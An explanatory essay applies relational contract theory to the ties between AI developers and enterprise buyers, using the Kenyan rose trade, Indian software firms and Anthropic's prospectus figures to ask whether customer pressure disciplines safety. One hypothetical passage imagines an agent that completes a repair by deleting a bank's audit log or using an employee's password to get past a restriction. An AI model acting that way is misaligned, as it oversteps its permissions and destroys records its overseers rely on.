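# Relational contracts between AI developers and enterprise customers, and whether they discipline safety

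## What a relational contract is and why enterprise AI purchases resemble one

A relational contract is an agreement that two parties keep because they value their future dealings, not because a court would enforce it. Economists use the idea to explain why firms honour understandings that are unwritten or couldn't be proved in court. For example, a supplier might rush an order for an old customer, who overlooks a late delivery in return. Organisations that buy artificial intelligence often have a similar relationship with the companies that sell it. A few developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the large models that banks, drug makers and software firms now use daily. These enterprise customers test models before buying, monitor their performance afterwards and can switch to a rival.

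A developer whose largest customers do all this may build safer models as a result, but much depends on what those customers can see and whether they would leave over harm to somebody else.

### Formal and relational contracts

A bakery might buy flour from the same mill every week under a formal contract, meaning written terms that a court or arbitrator can enforce. The contract fixes the price, the weight and the delivery day. If a sack is underweight, the baker can prove it to a judge by weighing it. But the baker can't see how carefully the mill cleans and blends its grain, only the flour that results. If poor flour makes the dough rise badly for two weeks, both the baker and the miller can tell that the flour is the problem, but the baker would struggle to prove it to a judge because the miller could blame the oven.

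Economists call the quality of that flour observable but not verifiable, because both parties can see it but neither can prove it to a court. Short weight is both observable and verifiable. Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser (2023), in *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts*, give the example of a firm that catches a security guard asleep. Without a third party to confirm what the firm saw, it cannot make legally enforceable pay depend on it.

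Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, describe two limits of formal contracts. The parties must specify the terms in advance, and an outsider must be able to check afterwards whether they were met. A relational contract can rest on results that only the two parties observe, or that would be impractical to describe beforehand. Because no outsider will enforce it, it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each side must expect to lose more from the damaged relationship than it gains by breaking its word. The two kinds of contract usually operate together. Baker and colleagues mention a 1,700-page agreement between General Motors and the United Auto Workers that still had important gaps, which informal understandings covered.

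The miller stays honest to keep the baker's future orders. Game theorists start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. A miller who met the baker only once would ship the cheap flour. When the two meet every week, the miller has to weigh a single saving on grain against the profit on all the later orders the baker might cancel. If both know which delivery will be the last, the miller has no reason to take care over it. The baker foresees this, so good flour the week before earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the first. Yet as Fahn and colleagues recount, researchers have known since the 1950s that people often cooperate in the early rounds of such games even when the end is fixed.

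Legal scholars use the term more broadly, to include the trade customs and institutions around a deal. MacLeod (2014), in *The Economics of Relational Contracts*, notes that economists have narrowed it to two parties trading in a repeated game, and distinguishes two reputations that a seller might want to protect. One is for the quality of its goods, which brings in future buyers whether or not the seller has promised them anything. The other is for keeping promises and fixing problems. An AI developer has a stake in both. It may train a careful model because the market pays for careful models, and it may also promise one large customer fair warning before changing the model that customer depends on.

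Gibbons and Henderson (2016) argue that the promises in a relational contract must be clear as well as credible, so that both sides understand them the same way. A baker and a miller can manage this easily because bakers have agreed for generations on what good flour is. "A safe model" has no such settled meaning, so a buyer and a developer could each act in good faith on different ideas of it. Gibbons borrows the economist Oliver Williamson's description of relational contracts as "deals that start when you sign them". The description fits enterprise AI because, after the purchase, the parties keep discovering what the product can do and how it fails.

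### How manufacturers dealt with one another

Much of this theory draws on fieldwork by Stewart Macaulay. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), he interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, and found that firms often planned their dealings loosely and seldom turned to the law when a deal went wrong. One large packaging manufacturer audited its orders for five days in each of four years. It had either not agreed terms with the customer or not formed a binding contract at all in 75 per cent of the 1953 orders and 59.5 per cent of the 1956 orders. This was risky because the firm printed each customer's design on the packaging and could not sell it to anyone else.

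When a problem arose, one purchasing agent told Macaulay, "You get the other man on the telephone and deal with the problem." Macaulay asked 12 purchasing agents and ten sales managers about litigation, and none had ever taken part in a contract case that went through trial. Instead, unhappy customers applied pressure by placing no more orders and telling other buyers why. Some industrial buyers also sent report cards to a supplier's top management, who could then press the salesman or production supervisor responsible for the D's and F's. Sellers had some leverage too, particularly if they had an exclusive process or if replacing them would involve cost and delay.

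Macaulay called these findings preliminary and warned of sampling bias; nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and none made food, textiles or scientific instruments. The findings are good evidence that commerce can run on informal sanctions, but weaker evidence that such sanctions can enforce every quality a buyer might want. Macaulay thought they worked partly because buyers could test most of the goods and had little room for honest disagreement about them. This is only partly true of AI models. A customer can check whether a model has summarised a file correctly, but cannot so easily check what it would do in a situation the customer hasn't tested.

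He also found that firms used careful written terms when the performance was complex and lasted a long time, or when a default could do great harm. He expected airlines to bargain for precise, enforceable obligations from aircraft makers. Sellers could want written terms too, such as an air conditioning maker that sold to motels in the South and wanted to disclaim liability for business lost if the equipment failed in August. An enterprise AI contract could include both precise obligations for the developer and limits on its liability.

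### The consumer and the bank

A person who pays a monthly subscription for a chatbot has very little of this kind of relationship with the developer. The subscriber accepts standard terms, sees only their own conversations and cannot tell whether a bad answer reflects bad luck or a careless developer. If the subscriber cancels, nobody at the company calls to ask why. Consumers in large numbers can still punish a poor product by damaging the seller's reputation for quality, but this does not depend on an understanding between two parties who know each other.

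Suppose a bank wants a model to read loan applications and draft letters to its clients. It first pilots two or three developers' models on old applications whose correct outcomes its staff already know. Its security team then checks where the documents go, who can read them, and whether an outsider could trick the model into revealing one client's finances to another. The bank signs a one-year contract with one developer. During the year it logs errors and complains to a named account manager, and before renewal it tests the rival models again. The developer knows all this and roughly what the account is worth.

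This bank is invented, but real buyers have taken several of the same steps. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that the drug maker Novo Nordisk evaluated many models before it built a system around Anthropic's model, Claude, to compile clinical trial reports. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had used only OpenAI's models in its office software, but switched to Claude after finding that it handled spreadsheets and presentations better. The design company Figma chose Claude for a tool that turns typed instructions into working apps and kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Macaulay's manufacturers similarly split their orders between suppliers so that one default would not stop the assembly line.

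Enterprise AI purchases are less like relational contracts in how long the parties expect the relationship to last. Some of the salesmen in Macaulay's study had dealt with the same purchasing agent for up to 25 years. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the finance chief of Fireblocks, a digital-asset company, says of AI that "you can't make a three- or five-year bet in this space", because a competitor may leap ahead of everyone else. A customer that expects another developer to take the lead can credibly threaten to leave, but a developer that expects to lose the customer to the next leader anyway has less future business to protect by behaving well now.

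### Four things a buyer may care about

People in the industry use "safety" for several qualities, which customers have different reasons to pay for. Four of these are reliability, data handling, the model's conduct in the customer's systems, and dispositions that harm people other than the customer.

Reliability means that the model gets facts right, follows instructions and is available when the staff need it. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, described the customer's question to Kahn as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" The bank in the example quickly learns whether its model is reliable, and an unreliable model harms the bank directly.

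Data handling covers what happens to the text a customer sends and receives. Some customers ask for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the developer stores none of that text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that keeps the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, while still allowing checks for misuse. Anthropic says it developed the system with more than 100 customers in industries including financial services and healthcare. Buyers evidently care enough about data handling to negotiate over it at length, and a developer will redesign its product to suit them.

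The model's conduct in the buyer's systems became a separate concern once companies began to use models as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. Suppose the bank asks an agent to fix a fault in its payments software. The agent fixes it, but deletes an audit log that was blocking the repair, or uses an employee's password to get past a restriction. The job is a success by the standard of reliability, but the bank would still be alarmed and would have good reason to raise the matter with the developer.

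A disposition is the way a model tends to act across situations, including rare ones and ones its buyers never test. Some dispositions harm people other than the customer. A model that drafts a bank's letters might also give another user working instructions for a biological weapon, or break into an unrelated company's network to finish a task. The bank would lose nothing and might never hear of it. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a transaction an externality.

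The categories classify the harm and who bears it, so one model, or even one disposition, can cause trouble in several of them. A model disposed to get around restrictions might do so on the bank's servers one day and on a stranger's the next. Kahn writes that many customers find it harder to push Claude into explaining how to make a bioweapon, revealing company secrets or spewing hate speech, and these three failures fall into different categories. A leaked secret is a failure of data handling, and a chatbot that abuses the bank's clients on the bank's own website is misconduct in the buyer's systems. A bioweapon recipe threatens everyone, and the bank bears only a very small share of that risk.

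### The case for customer pressure and the case against

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the optimistic argument in commercial terms. He told Kahn that businesses "value trust and reliability" and that Anthropic's safety work helped it build models they wanted. Research on making models follow human intentions, or on why they produce a given output, also addresses problems that a bank's risk officers have. Amodei contrasts this with consumer products, where companies tend to earn money from advertising and so have a reason to make the product addictive. There are signs that buyers respond to safety. Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed that company towards closer ties with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Fortune (2026), in an article otherwise critical of Amodei's public warnings about AI, says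 that those warnings won over enterprise buyers, among others. If this is right, a developer that neglects safety will lose its best-paying customers to one that does not, without a regulator or court having to intervene.

The sceptical argument starts from what the customer is paying for. A bank will spend money to avoid errors in its loan files and leaks of its clients' data. It has little reason to pay extra for a lower chance of a catastrophe elsewhere, since nearly all of the benefit would go to others, and the bank would get its share even if another customer paid. The sales record also fits this argument. Kahn reports that Claude has won enterprise customers largely by doing their tasks better than rival models, above all in coding. Sellers don't always describe safety as a commercial advantage either. In February, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei told the podcast host Dwarkesh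 Patel that Anthropic was under enormous commercial pressure and that its safety work made things harder still. Where a developer does take care, the cause may lie outside the market. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a 2026 commentary, lists customers among five places where the authority to hold back a developer's next model might lie, and concludes that none is currently set up to use it.

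## When a promise holds without a court

A relational contract has to be self-enforcing. Economists express this as an inequality, the self-enforcement condition, which compares the developer's one-time gain from breaking a promise today with the profit it would later lose if the customer left.

### Weighing one lapse against the account

Suppose a bank uses a model to read loan applications, and the model's developer has promised, in conversation but not in the contract, to test every new version on documents like the bank's before putting it into service. Testing takes engineers' time and computing power, so the developer saves an amount g, called the temptation, by skipping it once.

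The detection probability, q, is the chance that the bank then notices something is wrong and leaves. If its staff would catch an error half the time, and the bank would leave over one in five of the errors they caught, q is 0.1.

If the bank leaves, the developer loses π, the relationship rent, in every later quarter. π is less than the bank's bill because the developer no longer has to serve the bank and can sell some of the freed capacity to someone else.

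Profit next quarter is worth less than profit today, so next quarter's π has to be multiplied by a discount factor, δ, the following quarter's by δ², and so on. The discount factor also includes the chance that the relationship lasts that long. If a dollar next quarter is worth 98 cents now, and there is a 97 per cent chance that the bank will still be a customer then, δ is 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.95. The developer's total loss, L, is

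L = δπ + δ²π + δ³π + …

Multiplying the whole series by δ gives the same series without its first term. So δL = L − δπ, which rearranges to L = π · δ/(1 − δ). A developer that skips the tests gains g for certain and loses L with probability q. Care is therefore worth taking if

g ≤ q · π · δ/(1 − δ)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the bank's account is worth $2 million a quarter in rent and δ is 0.95. Then δ/(1 − δ) is 19, and the future of the account is worth $38 million to the developer. If the bank is certain to notice a lapse and leave (q = 1), the developer will resist any temptation up to $38 million. The limit falls to $19 million if q is 0.5 and to $0.38 million if q is 0.01. A developer that could save $1 million by skipping the tests would therefore run them in the first two cases and skip them in the third. It would break even if q were about 0.026.

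Lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.90 changes the 19 to 9 and reduces the limit under certain detection from $38 million to $18 million. Late discovery also helps a careless developer. If the bank discovers the lapse a year late, every lost payment comes four quarters later, and the $38 million limit falls to about $31 million.

A developer might also skip the tests every quarter, saving g each time until the bank catches it. Both the saving and the risk of being caught then repeat, and the algebra gives the same limit. The condition therefore covers a policy of carelessness as well as a single lapse.

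A customer that bargains the price down to the developer's cost reduces π to zero, which leaves the developer with nothing to lose by giving in to even a small temptation. Watson's *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* (2021) traces this point to models of repeat purchases from around 1980, in which prices above the competitive level give firms a reason to keep quality high. Olken's *Firms and Contracts Lecture 1* (2008) sets out a compact version by the economist Jean Tirole. A supplier spends G each period to provide good quality, which is worth H to the buyer, and the relationship has a fixed chance of ending each period. The buyer can pay at most H, so good quality is sustainable only if the chance of ending is no more than 1 − G/H. If quality costs 40 per cent of what it is worth, the arrangement can survive a 60 per cent chance of ending each period, but if it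 costs 90 per cent, the limit is 10 per cent. A margin that looks excessive may therefore be what gives the developer a reason to take care that the buyer can't verify.

### Necessary, sufficient and still not enough

Game theorists derive a version of this condition for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Relational Contracts*, a review of the empirical research, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2023) call its two sides the value of the relationship and the temptation to deviate. In their version, each player always sees what the other did, so q is 1.

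MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) are credited with proving that the comparison is both necessary and sufficient for a self-enforcing agreement to exist. At the time, theorists did not know how to characterise the equilibria of a repeated game, meaning the sets of plans from which no player gains by departing alone. MacLeod and Malcomson were studying employment. As Watson describes their model, a court could verify only whether the worker had a job, while the firm could also see how hard the worker tried. Because of their result, we don't need to list every scheme of rewards and punishments the parties might invent before asking whether an informal promise could hold.

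The customer can break promises as well. Suppose the bank has hinted that it will extend the model to all its branches if the developer first builds some features for it. Once the features exist, the bank can decide not to follow through. Under certain conditions, both parties' promises can hold as long as the relationship is worth at least as much to the two of them together as they would gain in total by breaking their word. If the developer would gain $10 million and the bank $4 million, the relationship must be worth at least $14 million in total. The parties can then adjust the price so that each would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking its word.

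This condition is more useful for ruling out promises than for predicting which ones people will keep, because people may not cooperate even when it holds. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cheating by both sides is always an equilibrium too, since a player who expects to be cheated does best by cheating. Macchiavello and Morjaria report that laboratory subjects do cooperate more when the condition holds, but much less than the theory predicts. One likely reason is that the condition leaves out how much a player loses by cooperating with someone who cheats. A bank that would be ruined by misplaced trust will hesitate longer than one that would only be inconvenienced, even if the developer's incentives are the same.

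### Ownership and the temptation to renege

The temptation to break a promise depends partly on who owns the good being traded. Baker and colleagues model an upstream party that makes a good each period and a downstream party that wants to use it. The good is worth less in an alternative use. No court can measure its quality, so the downstream party encourages high quality by promising a bonus. If the upstream party is an employee, the downstream party owns the good and can keep it without paying the bonus, but if the upstream party is an independent supplier, the downstream party must buy the good to use it.

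Suppose the promised payment is $10 and the good would sell for $6 elsewhere. An employer that breaks its promise saves the whole $10, while a customer of an independent supplier must still pay at least $6, saving $4 at most. But an independent supplier has a reason to spend effort raising the good's value elsewhere, because this strengthens its bargaining position even if it does nothing for the customer. The supplier may also be tempted to sell to others when the outside price jumps, and Baker and colleagues find that bringing production inside the firm makes sense where supply prices vary widely. Ownership therefore changes which promises the parties can keep, and neither arrangement is always better.

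In most enterprise AI, the developer resembles the independent supplier because it owns the model and the bank pays for access. The bank can't keep using the model while refusing to pay. But the developer has reason to work on whatever attracts its other customers, such as a high score on a public coding test, and this may not make the model any better at handling loan files.

Baker and colleagues also show that a tolerable fallback can make a good relational contract impossible. If the parties can do nearly as well by trading at arm's length after a broken promise, ending the relationship isn't much of a punishment. Easy switching for AI buyers raises q, but the competition that makes switching easy also tends to lower π and δ.

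### Bad luck and hidden intentions

The basic condition assumes that rent stays the same from one quarter to the next and that only a careless developer loses the customer. Levin (2003) examined both assumptions in settings where the buyer can't see how hard the seller worked or what the work cost it that period. According to the summary in *The Value of Relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015), if both parties are risk-neutral, can pay each other freely and can both see what the buyer does, the best relational contract is stationary, meaning its terms repeat every period. The parties can settle a good or bad result with an immediate payment, so they don't need to defer rewards or punishments.

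A promised bonus stops working as an incentive when only the buyer can judge the quality of the work. A bank that had promised one would be tempted to call good work poor and keep the money. Levin found that under the best contract for this situation, trade continues on unchanged terms while performance stays above a threshold, and the relationship ends if performance falls below it. The buyer also loses when the relationship ends, so it has little reason to complain falsely.

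Under this arrangement, a careful developer can still lose the account through bad luck. Suppose the bank would leave after a lapse with probability 0.5, as before, but there is also a 5 per cent chance each quarter that it will blame a careful developer for a bad run of results and leave. Care now reduces the risk of losing the account by 45 percentage points instead of 50. The account is also worth less, because even a careful developer will probably lose it sooner. With the same π and δ, its future value falls from $38 million to about $19.5 million, and the largest temptation that the developer resists falls from $19 million to about $8.8 million. A buyer that leaves at the first sign of trouble can therefore weaken the incentive it meant to create, and better evidence about the cause of a failure helps more than leaving quickly.

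Parties may also be wrong about what the relationship is worth to each other. Halac (2012), in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*, studies a principal who pays an agent for work. Only the principal knows how good its alternatives are. A principal with excellent alternatives loses little if the relationship ends, so it can't credibly promise large bonuses. If it sets the terms, it will want to pretend its alternatives are poor, get the agent's best work and then refuse to pay the bonus. If the agent sets the terms, a principal with poor alternatives will want to appear ready to leave, so that the agent asks for less.

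The choice of contract can never fully settle the agent's doubts about the principal's commitment, because an uncommitted principal would be even more eager to make any offer that signalled strong commitment. The agent learns the truth only when the principal breaks a promise or turns down an offer. In some of Halac's equilibria, incentives start weak and strengthen as the agent grows more confident, but default also becomes more likely. She cites IBM, which dropped its unwritten no-layoffs policy in the 1990s, and First Boston and Goldman Sachs, which unexpectedly cut their discretionary bonuses. At Eastman Kodak, fears of a takeover weakened informal assurances so much that the company introduced a formal plan guaranteeing severance pay.

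A bank buying AI could easily be the uncommitted principal, hinting at a company-wide rollout to get an engineering team's attention while planning to switch at renewal. Halac notes that the analysis is very similar when the agent has the private information. A developer may know that it intends to move its scarce computing power to consumer products next year, while its enterprise customers still believe that it needs their business. The condition depends on the developer's own estimate of π, which the bank can't see.

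### Kenyan roses

Economists have trouble testing the condition because companies don't record what they could have gained by cheating, and nobody can look up what a relationship is worth. Macchiavello and Morjaria found a trade in which the gain from cheating can be measured using market prices.

Kenyan growers can export roses through the Dutch auctions, which inspect the flowers and guarantee payment, or sell them directly to foreign buyers, usually wholesalers. Direct trade is cheaper and lets both sides plan, but it depends on trust. A buyer can refuse to pay and claim that the roses arrived wilted, and a court could not easily find out whether they did. Of 74 producers surveyed, only 32 had a written contract with their main buyer, and fewer than a third of those contracts had any terms on volume, quality or delivery dates.

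Suppose a grower has promised a buyer 10,000 roses at 10 cents each, and the auction price rises to 14 cents. The grower could gain $400 by sending the roses to auction. If the grower delivers, the buyer could gain $1,000 by not paying. These gains add up to $1,400, the auction value of the roses. For both sides to keep their word, the relationship must therefore be worth at least $1,400 to them combined.

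Growers' temptation to break their promises and sell at auction peaks at predictable times, especially in the week of Valentine's Day, when auction prices are about 40 per cent higher than in an average week and growers ship more roses. Macchiavello and Morjaria used customs records of every rose export over four seasons to find the peak week for each pair of traders. In the season before the 2008 violence, the roses traded in a pair's peak week were worth 384 per cent of the average relationship's weekly revenue. The relationships could withstand a temptation of that size, so they were worth at least roughly four weeks' sales.

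If a relationship is already at its limit, an unexpected 10 per cent rise in the auction price should make the parties cut the quantity by about 10 per cent, to keep the total temptation the same. The elasticity of quantity with respect to price should therefore be −1. The estimate was close, at −0.936, but its standard error of 0.37 means that the data are compatible with anything from about −0.2 to −1.7. The researchers also found that relationships were no more likely to end in weeks when auction prices were high. Together these results suggest that traders reduce their promises to what they can keep. In their 2023 review, the same economists add that high relationship values aren't a sign of a healthy market, since many worthwhile deals probably never happen for lack of trust.

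Ethnic violence after the disputed election of December 2007 was a more direct test, hitting some growing regions and not others. Growers in the affected regions reported that half their workers were missing on average, compared with 1 per cent elsewhere, and none of the 74 surveyed had expected the violence. They could no longer fill every order, and they put their direct buyers first. Their auction sales fell by about half, while their sales to direct buyers fell by only about 16 per cent. Auction prices were higher than most direct buyers were paying, so a grower who cared only about that month's income would have sent the remaining roses to auction.

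Some growers also paid to keep their promises, by hiring guards or setting up camps where threatened workers could live. After adjusting for differences between the firms and their workers, Macchiavello and Morjaria found that growers that sold only at auction lost about 40 percentage points more of their workforce than those that sold only to direct buyers. The comparison covers 42 growers, and without the full adjustment the gap is smaller and not statistically significant. *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry* (Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2021) also reports smaller losses of workers and production among firms with direct relationships, but it is hardly an independent check, because two of the same researchers studied the same events.

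The simplest version of the theory, in which the best contract is stationary (its terms stay the same over time), fits the evidence less well. It implies that an old relationship should be worth no more than a new one, but among the rose traders, a relationship with 10 per cent more past shipments was worth about 6 per cent more. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this by adding reputation to the model. In their version, neither side knows at first whether the grower can deliver reliably, and each successful shipment makes both more confident.

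The data also support an odder prediction of their model, that during the violence growers in the affected regions would be most reliable towards buyers they had dealt with for a moderate length of time. New relationships weren't yet worth much sacrifice, and in very old ones the buyer was already convinced that the grower was reliable, so one missed delivery in a crisis would hardly change its mind. Reliability peaked at around 500 past shipments, and about a quarter of the relationships in the affected regions had passed that point.

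### Indian software

Custom software is a closer comparison to AI than roses are. *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting* (Banerjee and Duflo, 2000) covers 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that wrote software to order. According to Olken, the clients were large corporations, and nobody knew how difficult a project would be until the work began. When a project ran late, each side could blame the other, so written terms gave neither much protection.

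Software firms and their clients had two main ways to deal with overruns. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm pays for extra work. This protects the client from a careless firm but tempts the client to keep changing its mind. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for the hours used, which suits an honest firm but exposes the client to a dishonest one. Banerjee and Duflo reasoned that clients would accept time-and-materials terms only from firms they had reason to trust, such as those they had hired before or established firms with a track record.

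Young firms were less likely to get time-and-materials terms. They also paid a share of the overruns about 15 percentage points larger, according to the results Olken reproduces. Reputation therefore affected who paid for overruns, but the same tables show no significant link between a firm's reputation and the size of its overruns.

This study is weaker evidence for the condition than the Kenyan one. It doesn't measure what a firm could gain by cheating or what a client was worth to it. Macchiavello and Morjaria also point out that a survey taken at one time can't separate reputation from unobserved differences between firms and clients. Older firms might have better managers or choose easier clients. The Indian data support a narrower claim, that buyers who can't rely on a contract look at a seller's record and set their terms accordingly.

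### How far the comparison with AI goes

Enterprise AI shares the main problem of both trades, which is that the buyer can be badly served and unable to prove it. The resemblance to Indian software is especially close. If a model misreads a bank's loan files, the fault may lie with the developer's training of the model, the bank's instructions or the old database that connects them, and each side can blame the other. Clients will probably also make developers they don't yet know carry more of the risk, as clients did in the Indian software trade.

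The differences mostly make the condition harder to satisfy. A wholesaler knows within days whether its roses have arrived, so q for a missed delivery is close to 1. Many lapses by an AI developer are much harder for the customer to see. If the buyer caught and punished a lapse only one time in a hundred, a rose relationship worth 384 per cent of weekly revenue would deter it only when the seller stood to gain no more than just under 4 per cent of a week's revenue.

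An AI developer's temptation to break its promise is also harder to see. Anyone in the flower trade can look up the auction price and work out what a grower would gain by cheating that week. Nobody outside an AI developer knows how much it would save by cutting a round of tests short, or earn by releasing a model a month early, so customers can't tell when to be wary. They also can't scale back the promise in advance, as the rose traders did before Valentine's Day.

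An AI customer that already uses two or three developers' models can also move work between them much faster than the growers' buyers could change suppliers. Ksoll and colleagues found that global buyers could not shift their orders to other suppliers during the violence. Even in normal times, according to the American Economic Association's account of the research, buyers would rather stay with growers they trust than look for untested ones.

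A developer's long clean record may be less reassuring to a buyer than it seems. During the crisis, rose growers protected their oldest buyer relationships less than their medium-length ones, because they had little left to prove about their reliability. A developer whose customers already consider it reliable might similarly judge that one hidden shortcut won't change their minds.

Scale is the largest difference, and it can work in the customers' favour. The average grower in the Kenyan data had about three direct buyers and sent each of them different roses. An AI developer sells the same model to many customers at once, so a lapse in training affects all of them, and the expected losses add up. A hundred banks like the one in the example, each with a q of 0.01, would together deter a temptation of $38 million. They could deter more by talking to one another. Olken describes how the medieval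 Maghribi traders, who shared a language and a network, told each other about dishonest partners, so anyone who cheated one trader risked losing business with all of them.

A developer can also save far more by cutting corners on a model that serves everyone than by skipping one bank's tests, so the temptation grows along with the punishment. The losses add up only across customers that would leave. A wholesaler whose roses fail to arrive bears the loss and decides whether to order again. But when a model helps a stranger do harm, the banks that pay for the model may notice and stay. In that case q is zero for each of them, and having more such banks as customers doesn't add to the developer's losses.

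## How long the relationship lasts and what losing a customer costs

The bank in the earlier example had a 97 per cent chance of staying with its developer from one quarter to the next, and its account earned the developer $2 million a quarter in rent. Those figures were invented, but they can now be compared with Anthropic's business. A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to describe its customers and contracts in a prospectus. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results in an amendment a week later.

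### Most of the revenue is uncommitted

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from enterprise customers that pay for what they use, rather than from long contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that these customers accounted for about $13.1 billion, or roughly 80 per cent, of the company's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of the revenue involves no long-term commitment, and the contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with limited or no notice.

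The 80 per cent is only a rough guide to the enterprise share. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, calls the same figure usage-based sales, which is safer because a lone programmer may also pay by use, while the seats a law firm buys for its staff count as subscriptions. *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra, has a more direct measure, which also shows that large buyers dominate. Customers that each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September brought in $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent of revenue.

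At the end of June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026), this includes deferred revenue, which customers have generally paid in advance, and amounts under non-cancelable arrangements that the company hasn't yet counted as revenue. The total rose to $13.8 billion by the end of September, but sales grew faster, so it fell from about 12 weeks of revenue at the second quarter's pace to less than 11 weeks at the third quarter's. Anthropic will earn some of this revenue over several years, so only part of each total was committed for the following quarter.

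Anthropic's own obligations are much firmer. It owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September, nearly all of it for computing. That is five times the revenue its customers have contracted to provide over any period. Kahn reports that Anthropic has therefore been trying to move enterprise customers into non-cancelable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, in return for a discount on tokens, the small units of text by which developers charge. Some advisers to buyers recommend the opposite. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Proposed IPO Opens a Trifecta of Opportunities For Them* advises companies to avoid long-term contracts and keep their systems flexible, because OpenAI could, like BlackBerry, be first into its market and first out.

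A customer on a short contract may still stay for a long time. Macaulay's salesmen kept the same customers for decades without decades-long contracts. The discount factor, δ, depends on how long the developer expects the customer to stay, whether or not the customer has promised to.

### A threat the customer can carry out

Paying by use makes the threat to leave credible, because the customer can leave without permission or penalty. It also lets the customer punish the developer by moving only part of its work. If the bank's staff find that a new version of the model misreads handwritten income statements, they can send a tenth of the files to a rival the next morning, and the rest later if the developer doesn't fix the fault. The bank loses little by doing this, so the developer has good reason to expect it. The bank also avoids ending a good relationship over what might have been bad luck.

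However, the developer may not recognise the punishment. A 10 per cent fall in usage could equally mean a quiet month for lending or a finance department that wants a smaller bill, so the bank still has to explain why it cut its usage.

The larger the account, the more the developer minds losing it. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers above the $100,000 mark in September, and they spent just under $2.2 million a year on average. More than 1,900 of them spent at least $1 million, and about 250 spent at least $10 million. The hypothetical bank would be one of the larger customers, since $2 million a quarter in rent implies a bill of more than $8 million a year.

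A few accounts are far larger. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. No customer exceeded 10 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, but the top five together still supplied about a quarter, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average. Losing one of those accounts would show in the company's published results, as would a lapse that drove away a few hundred banks, but losing the one bank would not.

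A customer's bill also overstates what the developer would lose if the customer left. About 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months came through its cloud partners, chiefly Amazon and Google, which take a share. Sacra explains that Anthropic records everything the customer pays through a partner as revenue and then deducts the partner's share as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only the part it keeps. A customer that pays $10 million through a cloud platform therefore adds more to Anthropic's reported revenue than it would to OpenAI's, even if both developers would lose the same profit when it left.

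Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its profit on a typical enterprise account. Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third, but some of that spending went to developing new models. PitchBook (2026) puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33 per cent. That figure includes the cost of serving 910 million people who pay nothing, so the margin on enterprise customers is probably higher.

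### How many customers stay

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent. This measure normally compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, counting those that left as zero. At 900 per cent, a group that spent $1 million then would spend $9 million now. We can infer little about δ from this figure, because growth in some accounts can offset the loss of others. Retention would also be 900 per cent if customers responsible for half the original spending had left and the rest now spent 18 times as much.

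PitchBook estimates OpenAI's enterprise retention at 88 per cent and says that 41 per cent of its subscribers leave within a year. If the first figure is the share of business customers that stay for a year, about 3 per cent of them leave each quarter, much as in the bank example, compared with about 12 per cent of subscribers. If a dollar next quarter is again worth 98 cents today, the multiplier δ/(1 − δ) is nearly 19 for businesses and about 6 for subscribers. A dollar of quarterly rent from an enterprise would then give OpenAI about three times as much reason to behave well as a dollar from a subscriber.

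These are an analyst's estimates. The 88 per cent may measure revenue rather than customers, because PitchBook compares it with a benchmark for net revenue retention. A customer count would also not show when customers stay but move most of their work elsewhere. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI in 2026, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Anthropic could still count it as a retained customer.

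### Several suppliers at once

In January 2026 the venture capital firm a16z, which discloses that it has invested in OpenAI, published a survey of 100 executives at companies in the Global 2000, a list of very large firms. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* that 81 per cent of the companies were testing or using three or more families of models, up from 68 per cent less than a year before. An outside company ran the survey and chose the executives from its own database rather than at random, so the sample may lean towards firms that are ahead in adopting AI.

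Wang and colleagues also cite the data firm Yipit's panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies. About 85 per cent of them used OpenAI and nearly 55 per cent used Anthropic, so nearly 40 per cent or more must have used both.

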